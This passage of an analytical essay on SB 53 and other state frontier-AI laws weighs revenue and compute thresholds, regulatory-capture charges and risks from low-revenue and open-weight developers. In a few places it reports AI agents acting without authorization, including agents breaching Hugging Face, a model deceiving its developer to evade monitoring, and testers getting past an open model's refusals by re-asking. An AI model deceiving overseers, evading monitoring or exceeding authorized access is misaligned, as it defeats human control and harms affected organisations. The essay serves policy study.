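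Using one figure saves companies some work, but it also means all three states share the delay for fast-growing laboratories and the uncertainty about affiliates.

### The yearly review

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and send the legislature its recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The first report does not appear to have been published as of late 2026.

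The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align California's definitions with any adopted in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, estimated that the review could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, depending on staffing.

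SB 53 requires the department to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" developers, which allows for tests other than revenue. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank and no customers is well-resourced by any ordinary standard. The department could recommend counting investment or research spending as well as revenue. According to the committee's September analysis, the department could also propose criteria based on what models can do.

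The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, without new legislation, but not to bring in developers that were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly. The September amendments removed both the power and the duty. For smaller companies, the law retains only the legislature's finding that further legislation may be needed.

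Any change will therefore be slow. If the department recommends a new definition in January 2027 and the California legislature adopts it that year, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. New York and Illinois wrote the $500 million figure into their own laws, so each would have to amend its statute to follow.

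## Whether exempting smaller companies answers the charge of protecting incumbents

California legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 to spare start-ups, and supporters of such laws now cite it against the charge that the laws protect incumbents. The best-known person making that charge is David Sacks, a venture investor who was the White House's AI czar when SB 53 became law. Two weeks after Newsom signed it, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

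Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the post. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks's view is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies that have little revenue or spend little on training.

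Amodei's reply relies on an argument with four steps:

1. Safety duties cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company.
2. They therefore weigh more heavily on small companies.
3. A revenue threshold lifts the duties from small companies.
4. A law with such a threshold therefore can't shield incumbents from competition.

The first three steps are roughly right, but they matter less than either side assumes. The conclusion is too strong, because incumbents can benefit from a law in ways unrelated to what start-ups pay.

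### What compliance costs

The few published estimates of what these duties cost are weak. One comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Its *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* suggests that a frontier company would need between 1,070 and 2,810 hours to comply with New York's RAISE Act in the first year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so this is the work of about half to one and a third full-time employees.

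The estimate came from asking leading language models to read the Act and guess. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* justifies this method on the grounds that ordinary estimates of compliance costs are "notoriously unreliable". In that earlier exercise, the language models often gave figures close to the official ones, but with higher costs in later years. Agreement with the official figures is weak support for the method, since the article's criticism of those figures was that they may be too low. No published estimate seems to be based on what companies have actually spent under SB 53.

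At an assumed $150 an hour, AEI's range comes to between $160,000 and $420,000. It probably leaves out much of the cost of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't cover Illinois's annual audit. To be generous to the critics, suppose the full cost is $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Share taken by $420,000 | Share taken by $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.8% | 10% |
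| $500 million | 0.08% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.0008% | 0.01% |

The table assumes that every company pays the same, which isn't quite true. Google has more models to assess than a start-up with one, more users who might cause an incident, and more records for an auditor to read. But a company with a thousand times the revenue won't have a thousand times the compliance work, so the burden is still heavier for the smaller company relative to its revenue. Kahn accepts that large companies comply more easily, but replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. A restaurant is much cheaper to open than a frontier laboratory, though, so the comparison shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

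For a start-up, staff time may be scarcer than money. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes a typical portfolio company in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation with Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy. The company has perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law or politics. AEI's one employee would be a seventh of that company. Appenzeller says that writing an impact report would slow the team substantially, and that the fastest company tends to win in this business. His point is plausible, though he has an interest in the outcome.

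Percentages of revenue can overstate the burden of compliance, because any company that trains a frontier model has a great deal of money, whatever its sales. A start-up with no revenue and $1 billion in the bank can pay a compliance bill of $420,000 or $5 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to the bill, uses Heim and Koessler's estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing in mid-2024. The smaller bill is 0.6% of that amount and the larger is 7%.

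If a few million dollars in compliance costs wouldn't stop a company that can afford a frontier training run, the law would be a weak barrier to entry even without an exemption. The charge that it protects incumbents would then lose most of its force, and the exemption would be less valuable. For either to matter much, the duties would have to burden start-ups in ways besides expense, such as by delaying them for months or taking up their best researchers' attention.

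The cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the cost of paperwork. SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which is a small step toward lowering that barrier, but the cluster depends on later funding and would mainly help academic researchers.

### Which start-ups the exemption helps

A seven-person company usually doesn't need the revenue exemption, because the compute test already leaves it out. *SB 53 FAQs* says the bill will put no new regulation on early-stage start-ups, largely because they can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations. That is a good argument for the compute test, but it implies that the revenue test does nothing for most start-ups.

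The revenue test helps companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little so far, which could cross the threshold of 10^26 operations long before they have a legal department. Appenzeller says that some small teams with a few doctoral students have raised more than $100 million, and that some start-ups have spent that much on training within their first year.

In a 2026 interview with WIRED, Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, defended the $500 million threshold: "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." The interviewer, Maxwell Zeff, disagreed, naming Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars and might soon have the revenue too. Fernandez is right about ordinary start-ups, but they don't train frontier models. The companies Zeff named are potential competitors of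 Anthropic, and the revenue test spares them if they train models using more than 10^26 operations. For now, the exemption therefore helps the rivals that incumbents are accused of shutting out, though these rivals are few and well funded.

As computation gets cheaper, the compute test will exclude fewer small companies, and more of them should need the revenue test to stay exempt. If the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, as in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 will cost about $19 million by mid-2028. a16z's *SB 1047* argued that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover many more models than those of the technology giants, and so hurt start-ups. A revenue threshold answers that objection directly. Appenzeller now calls revenue "a lot better" than compute or training cost, because a company with half a billion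 dollars in sales usually has lawyers and accountants already. He adds that inflation will erode the revenue threshold, but far more slowly than faster chips erode a compute threshold.

Perault and Appenzeller still think that $500 million may catch some small companies. Their example is a start-up that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. They say SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google, but that would be true only if the start-up had also trained a frontier model and taken in more than $500 million over a full calendar year. If it did meet both tests, legislators could reply that it should hire a general counsel, which Perault concedes would be fair.

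a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes a broader claim, that many state AI bills burden even small developers with no ties to the state, and it gives proposals in California and New York as examples. As a description of SB 53's duties, this is wrong. A developer that has never started training a frontier model has none, wherever it is.

A smaller developer may still have to find out whether it is covered. Many start-ups build on open-weight models and, as Appenzeller points out, often can't learn how much compute went into them. If the original developer's compute counted toward the start-up's total, a small legal-software company might turn out to have a frontier model. Under SB 53's wording, most of these start-ups should not be covered, and asking a lawyer to confirm this costs much less than writing a framework.

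### Growth and sales near the threshold

A sharp threshold can make it unprofitable to grow a little. Suppose that crossing $500 million costs a developer $5 million a year, and that it keeps 20 cents of profit from each additional dollar of sales. It needs $25 million in extra sales to pay for the new duties:

$5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million

A developer that expects to sell between $500 million and $525 million would therefore earn more by stopping just short of $500 million, perhaps by delaying some contracts until January. At AEI's highest estimate, with the same assumed hourly rate, the range shrinks to about $2 million. The problem also affects only companies that grow slowly. A laboratory whose revenue triples each year would probably go from below the range to above it from one calendar year to the next, and it would be foolish to give up that growth to avoid a cost of 1% of revenue.

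A sale to a larger company raises a different problem, because the buyer's revenue counts toward the start-up's total. Google already has a framework and a team that maintains it, so adding one more model would cost it little. If a bank or car maker that has never trained a frontier model bought the start-up, the group would come under the heavier duties for the first time. An extra $5 million a year is unlikely to decide a $2 billion sale, but it slightly favors established AI companies as buyers, which the exemption is meant to avoid.

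Two start-ups could also hesitate to merge. If each has trained a frontier model and has $300 million in annual revenue, neither has to publish a framework, but the merged company would. Appenzeller raised this problem about New York's original spending test, and it applies equally to a revenue test. He expects most of the deliberate avoidance to come from large companies, which could pay someone abroad to train a model and then take it back as open source. That might lower a company's compute total, but not its revenue.

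### What incumbents could still gain

Amodei's reply is persuasive about direct costs. A duty that applies only to the leading companies raises their costs and not those of their smaller rivals, so a company that wanted to use paperwork to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to exempt them from most of it. But the added cost may be small. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading laboratories already did. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois audit law as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. If so, the state laws do little to protect the incumbents or hold them back.

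Anthropic's letter in support of SB 53, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows a commercial motive unrelated to start-ups. Anthropic warns that without the law, laboratories could face growing pressure to cut their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and it welcomes "a level playing field". A company that already pays for such programs benefits if OpenAI, Google and xAI can't save money by dropping theirs. This raises rivals' costs, but those rivals are also incumbents, and the public may well be better off. Anthropic also praises the exemption for smaller companies, arguing that they are less likely to develop powerful models. That argument concerns risk as well as fairness, and it applies poorly to companies that have billions of dollars but no customers.

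Critics also object, correctly, that the leading laboratories helped choose the threshold. California's first revenue figure came from Anthropic, and Terms.Law (2026) describes OpenAI pressing Governor Hochul to align New York's bill with California's. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft of a federal law, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The article notes that the company would be subject to the law. But California raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents, and the change freed more of Anthropic's potential rivals from the heavier duties.

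I think the laboratories' influence over what the law requires is more worrying than their influence over the threshold. A company can gain from a weak rule if it replaces a stricter one, and Anthropic's federal draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Whether the federal rules would be weaker depends on their details. Exempting start-ups doesn't address this concern, because the public could lose protection even if start-ups had no compliance costs.

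An incumbent can also use the burden on start-ups to argue against a law. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, accuses the company's co-founder Jack Clark of making a clearly false claim that the RAISE Act would harm small companies. The accusation is fair if "small" has its usual meaning, because the original Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. But the Act would have covered well-funded start-ups with few employees, so the accusation is less fair if "small" includes them.

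Sacks's other complaint is about a kind of law that none of these states has passed. He says a regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", with models waiting in a queue for testing and approval. A queue could be worse for a start-up with one product than for a company with ten. But SB 53 has no approval step, and a state office can't hold up a release under it.

Some accusations of regulatory capture concern other policies, so a revenue exemption in a state disclosure law doesn't address them. For example, WIRED reports that Anthropic, in a letter to the US government, accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying its models through distillation. Some researchers suspect that Anthropic's real aim is a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which could lead American businesses to use Anthropic's models instead.

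### Whether the duties will spread

A start-up that is exempt today may not be exempt in five years. SB 53's findings leave open further legislation on smaller companies, although no official can change the threshold without a vote of the legislature.

So far, states have added duties for the largest developers but have not extended existing duties to smaller ones. Illinois added an audit requirement. In October 2026, Anthropic asked Governor Newsom for further rules, including risk reports from large developers at least every six months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). Fernandez told WIRED that disclosure by the companies that build the most powerful systems is no longer enough.

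Each added duty makes crossing $500 million more expensive, because a growing company takes on all the duties at once. The $5 million in the example may look generous now but low in a few years. Zeff also suggests a better version of Fernandez's defense, that any company able to develop a powerful model should face the same regulations because the risks are the same. Legislators who accepted this argument would have to extend the duties to the companies that the revenue test now exempts. It is reasonable for investors to worry about that.

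It is harder to say whether the worry keeps them from investing. A venture investor is paying for the chance that a start-up becomes very large, so duties that begin at $500 million in revenue affect the outcome the investor hopes for. A known cost of 1% of revenue should hardly change the price an investor will pay, but investors can't estimate the cost of duties that haven't been written yet. Appenzeller's evidence of deterrence concerns Europe, where he says some founders have put off expanding because the rules are too complicated. This is weak evidence about California, because the EU's compute threshold has no revenue exemption and the EU's AI rules cover much more than frontier models.

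### Who changed position on SB 53

Opponents' response to the exemption suggests that the burden on start-ups was not their main objection to SB 53. Before the July 2025 hearing, when the bill had only a compute test, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. By September, legislators had added the revenue test, raised it to $500 million and removed the audit, but these groups had not changed their positions.

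The letter from the Chamber of Commerce and its two co-signers discusses the September text, so they had time to react to the last amendments, though some other groups may not have. The signers thanked the bill's author for the improvements, then objected to quarterly summaries of internal risks, special whistleblower rules for a single industry, and fines of $1 million for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

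In the part of the letter that the committee printed, the signers first object that the bill leaves out small developers. They don't complain there that it still burdens start-ups. One signer, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counts Google, Meta and Amazon among its members. Lobbyists for large companies were asking a state to regulate smaller competitors, which fits the charge of protecting incumbents better than anything in Anthropic's letter does. But they more likely wanted a different bill or none, since they also objected to the duties on their own members.

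Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 that September, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. In its letter to the committee, it credited SB 53 with relying on disclosure instead of the earlier bill's technical mandates, so the exemption was at most one of its reasons. Senator Wiener accepted both changes to the revenue test. He presented the bill as a way to show "that safety does not stifle success", but his statement to the committee doesn't mention revenue or start-ups.

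Later bills met the same resistance. In February 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's HB 286, although the bill applied only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. The bill also required plans to protect children, so the opposition isn't clear evidence of how critics respond to a revenue threshold. In Illinois, a16z's American Innovators Network and other trade groups opposed SB 315, which has the same revenue test as California's law, but the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

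Exempting smaller companies doesn't satisfy Perault's side. When he and Appenzeller first proposed better thresholds, the most common criticism was that they should seek good policy rather than exemptions from bad policy, and Perault agrees. Their firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate model development, whoever the developer is. Appenzeller also argues that a small model trained for one narrow task could be as dangerous as a large general one. If he is right, that weakens the case both for using compute to decide whom to regulate and for exempting developers with little revenue.

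## Dangerous models from developers with little revenue

Exempting developers with little revenue adds almost no risk to the public if such developers rarely build dangerous models. Anthropic took roughly that view in its letter supporting SB 53. The opposite view had appeared three months earlier in the expert report that California's governor requested.

In that report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that generic thresholds based on a developer's properties "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". Their main concern is under-inclusion, because many small organizations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. They add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by conventional measures such as head count.

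SB 53's compute test addresses the report's other concern, about large companies from other industries, but it does nothing about the small developers that the revenue test exempts. The report's warning is about "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and it was published before legislators had added any revenue test to the bill, so it doesn't evaluate SB 53 itself. How far the warning applies to the law depends on which companies have capable models and low sales, and on whether the revenue test or the compute test exempts them.

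### xAI and its owner's other companies

Elon Musk's xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3 in February 2025. Grok-3 was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 operations.

If SB 53, which took effect in 2026, had applied at the time, xAI would have had the basic duties from the start of the training run. The heavier duties would have depended on its 2024 revenue, and xAI's own revenue that year is unclear. But Musk also owned most of X, formerly Twitter, whose revenue was almost certainly well above $500 million. If he controlled both companies, as he seems to have done, they were affiliates even before they merged in March 2025, and X's revenue would have put xAI in the upper tier.

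xAI and X now belong to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), SpaceX had $18.67 billion in consolidated revenue in 2025. The unit containing xAI and X took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter. xAI is therefore far above the threshold today.

In early 2025, xAI would probably have had the heavier duties only because its owner also had a social network. The same team, with the same chips but ordinary venture investors, would have had only the basic duties for the same model.

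### Laboratories with more money than sales

Several American laboratories have ordinary investors and little or nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. It has said its first product will be a safe superintelligence and that it will do nothing else until then. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 and began selling a fine-tuning service that October. Reflection AI, which plans to publish the weights of its models, also raised $2 billion in October.

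Each of these companies could afford to train a frontier model. At Heim and Koessler's figure of about $70 million per training run, $2 billion would pay for 28 runs, not counting the cost of staff and experiments.

There seems to be no public information on the three developers' annual sales or on whether any of them has trained a model on that scale. If one has, it is a frontier developer with the basic duties, and its low revenue exempts it from writing a framework. If none has, the compute test exempts all three, whatever their revenue. Even a transparency report might not show whether a developer has trained a model on that scale, because SB 53 doesn't require the report to give the model's training compute.

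A newer company, Jeff Bezos's Prometheus, raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). It wants to build an "artificial general engineer", software that automates the design and manufacture of complex systems. SB 53 would cover its model only if the model counted as general-purpose, which is uncertain for a system that only does engineering. Its revenue is also hard to determine, because the sales of Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, count toward the total if he controls Prometheus.

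### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek, the usual example of a dangerous gap in revenue thresholds, is exempt from SB 53 because of the law's compute threshold rather than its revenue test. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a twenty-fourth of the compute threshold. On that estimate, DeepSeek would have no duties under SB 53 for this model even if it had $50 billion in sales.

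DeepSeek is also well funded. Cravath reports that it raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, in June 2026, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Its own revenue is unknown, but its founder runs a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would probably count as affiliate revenue.

Other Chinese developers are in the same position. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan (about $43 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models, has revenue far above $500 million. Neither company's known models reach 10^26 operations, so SB 53 treats the two companies alike.

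The table shows how SB 53 applies to each developer, given what outsiders know. The compute figures are estimates from Epoch AI, which labels those for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Training compute | Duties under SB 53 | What exempts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $18.67 billion in 2025, with SpaceX | Grok 4: 5.0 × 10^26 | Basic and heavier | Nothing |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | Unknown | Basic at most | Revenue, if it has begun a run above 10^26; otherwise compute |
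| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown | Basic, unless its revenue is above $500 million | Same |
| Reflection AI | Unknown | Unknown | Basic, unless its revenue is above $500 million | Same |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | DeepSeek-V3.2: 4.2 × 10^24 | None for this model | Compute |
| Z.ai | About $43 million in 2024 | GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10^24 | None for this model | Compute |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 | None for this model | Compute |
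| Alibaba | Far above $500 million | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 | None for this model | Compute |

On these figures, repealing the revenue test would change nothing for the four Chinese developers. It would add duties only for companies like the three American laboratories, and only if they have trained a frontier model.

This could change as Chinese training runs grow. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, would have needed about 17 times as much compute to reach 10^26. If Moonshot increased its compute fivefold a year, the rate for the most compute-intensive models, it would cross the threshold around October 2027. Its revenue wouldn't matter until then. Moonshot may cross the threshold sooner. Epoch AI's table from May 2026 has no compute estimate for the later Kimi K2.6 or for Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

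Epoch AI can infer a missing figure from benchmark scores, but that method would overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient developer.

### Danger before the first sale

A developer with a frontier model can pose catastrophic risks before it has any customers or revenue. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development, storage and internal use as well as its deployment. A model can escape its developer's control during training, or a thief can copy its weights from a company that has never sold anything.

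Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at finding unknown software flaws to release to the public, according to Cravath, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in widely used software. The model had this capability before any general release could have earned money from it. Anthropic was in the upper tier anyway because of its revenue from other models, but a new laboratory whose first model had similar capabilities would not be.

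Suppose such a laboratory trains its model in early 2027 and uses it privately for a year, perhaps to speed up its own research. It starts selling access in 2028, and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2029. It would not have to publish a framework until January 2030, almost three years after it finished the model.

SB 53 deals with this period most directly through the framework, which covers unreleased weights and internal use, but a small developer doesn't have to write one. It must still report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. But SB 53 doesn't require a small developer to monitor its models, so if it never looks for deception, it won't have any to report.

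Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case because it says it plans to sell nothing before the most dangerous stage of its work. A company with that plan could train a very powerful model and not have to publish anything about it for years.

### Published weights

Open-weight developers can spread a capability widely while earning little from it, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines without paying the developer.

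They also charge less for the use they do sell. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared prices for cyberattack exercises. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. If that ratio held for other work, DeepSeek would take in about $11 million for work that brought Anthropic $500 million. A developer with lower prices therefore needs much more use to reach a revenue threshold.

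Models with low sales can still be useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualized revenue.

Publishing the weights also removes most of the developer's control. AISI explains that a developer who keeps the weights private can monitor use, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw a model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

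Finding flaws in software is the best-documented danger from these models. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work backward from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's list of research findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 did this for Firefox. It produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. That is a serious capability for a model that comes from a company with modest sales and that anyone can download, though it is well short of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 calls a catastrophe.

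Defenders can download the same models. When OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

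Both points are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw once a model has found it, but nobody can issue an update that protects people from a new pathogen. The case for open weights is therefore stronger when the danger is cyberattacks than when it is biological weapons.

### How quickly followers catch up

Better algorithms and distillation let small developers use much less compute to reach a capability that the leaders already have. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the general capabilities index, and xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scores 147.4. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the two models are about equal. Yet Grok 4's estimated training compute is 86 times Kimi K2.5's. Even if the speculative Grok figure is ten times too high, xAI would still have used more than eight times as much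 compute.

Some followers may get part of their advantage by copying. According to Cravath, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba copied Claude through about 29 million exchanges, using 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba is a very large company, but a start-up could use the same method.

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones.

| Measurement | Published | Lag |
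|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

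Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that suit a technically trained beginner to some that need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The second is a long attack on a simulated network. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they contain no active defenders.

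AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. It warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two figures come from different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has since widened.

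The best closed models are further ahead of open-weight models in some respects than a lag of a few months may suggest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, and it did not refuse to help with attacks.

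Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's four-month estimate could be closer to eight months. The article notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly. AISI likewise thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open models can do.

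All these figures are below a year, which suggests that the most capable models mostly come from developers with high revenue, but that developers with little revenue are only a few months behind. The risk of exempting these followers depends on whether an ability is still dangerous once the leaders have had it for half a year. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before unrestricted versions appear. This makes exempting the followers less risky than exempting the leaders.

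But preparation works only if somebody tests the leaders' models for a danger and somebody can fix it in time. A follower's model may also combine abilities differently from the leaders' models, or the follower may publish it without the safeguards the leaders would have used.

### The case that revenue tracks risk

Revenue is some evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues criticize training compute as a measure because it doesn't account for how developers distribute their models or how widely people adopt them. Revenue partly fills that gap, at least for closed models, because a developer with high sales usually has many users. Their report also mentions the Dodd-Frank Act, which applies heightened scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Size is a sensible test for banks because a large bank does more damage when it fails than a small one does.

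The comparison works better for harms that add up over many users than for weapons. Suppose one person in ten million would seriously try to use a model to build a weapon. A model with 500 million users would have about 50 such users, while one with a million would probably have none. This is a reason to watch the popular model first, but it assumes that attackers use whatever model they already have. A determined attacker would look for a model that is capable enough and doesn't refuse, so the smaller developer's model may attract more attackers than its number of users would suggest.

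Revenue is also connected to how much computing power a company can buy. In Epoch AI's median projection, the cost of hardware for the largest training run about triples each year, reaching $200 billion by 2030. Epoch expects the trend to continue partly because AI companies' revenue has been growing at a similar pace. A company without revenue would have to raise that much entirely from investors, who so far have given the most to companies with customers. Cravath reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the first half of 2026, and that the company raised $65 billion in a single round. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion is about a ninth of the amount Anthropic raised in that round.

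This makes it unlikely that an exempt developer will lead the field for long. But an exempt developer could still train a model above 10^26 operations, because that threshold stays fixed while the price of reaching it falls.

The most direct evidence that small developers are less dangerous comes from the incidents of 2026. The developers in the publicly disclosed cases of AI agents acting without authorization are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have revenue far above $500 million. If small developers were just as dangerous, one might expect at least one of them to appear in these cases.

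The strength of that evidence depends on how many small frontier developers there are. Suppose that seven companies had frontier models in 2026, five above the revenue threshold and two below it, and that all were equally likely to have an incident. Of the 35 ways to choose four of these companies, five include only large ones, so the list would contain four large companies by chance one time in seven. With one small developer instead of two, it would happen one time in three. The record therefore only weakly supports the view that revenue tracks risk.

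Disclosure is also uneven, because the largest developers run more agents, employ more people to watch them and attract more journalists. SB 53's reporting duty doesn't correct for this, since it excludes many such incidents. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's network and hurts nobody might meet neither condition, so its developer might not have to report the break-in.

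The public may learn little about smaller companies even from the incidents that developers must report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will anonymize the yearly summaries it must produce from January 2027. California also can't fine a smaller frontier developer under SB 53 for failing to report.

The developer of an open-weight model may have nothing to disclose. If someone runs a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server and the model breaks into a hospital's network, Z.ai will probably never find out.

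## Spending thresholds and combinations of tests

A laboratory can operate for years without revenue, but it can't train a frontier model without spending a great deal of money. Some proposals therefore use a company's spending on AI research, instead of or alongside its revenue, to decide which developers to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for such a test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want frontier AI law to use an entity-based threshold, which depends on a property of the company rather than of any model. Their paper appeared in July 2025, when SB 53 still had only a compute test.

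### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan share the usual doubts about training compute. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. They also expect training compute to become harder to count. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute used to run it might count as training, which would make the total a poor guide to what the model can do. A developer could also use a frontier model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor with 5 × 10^25 operations. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor also counts as a frontier model, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. If two states decided differently, the successor would be a frontier model in only one of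 them.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some, so testing each model separately might reveal little cause for concern.

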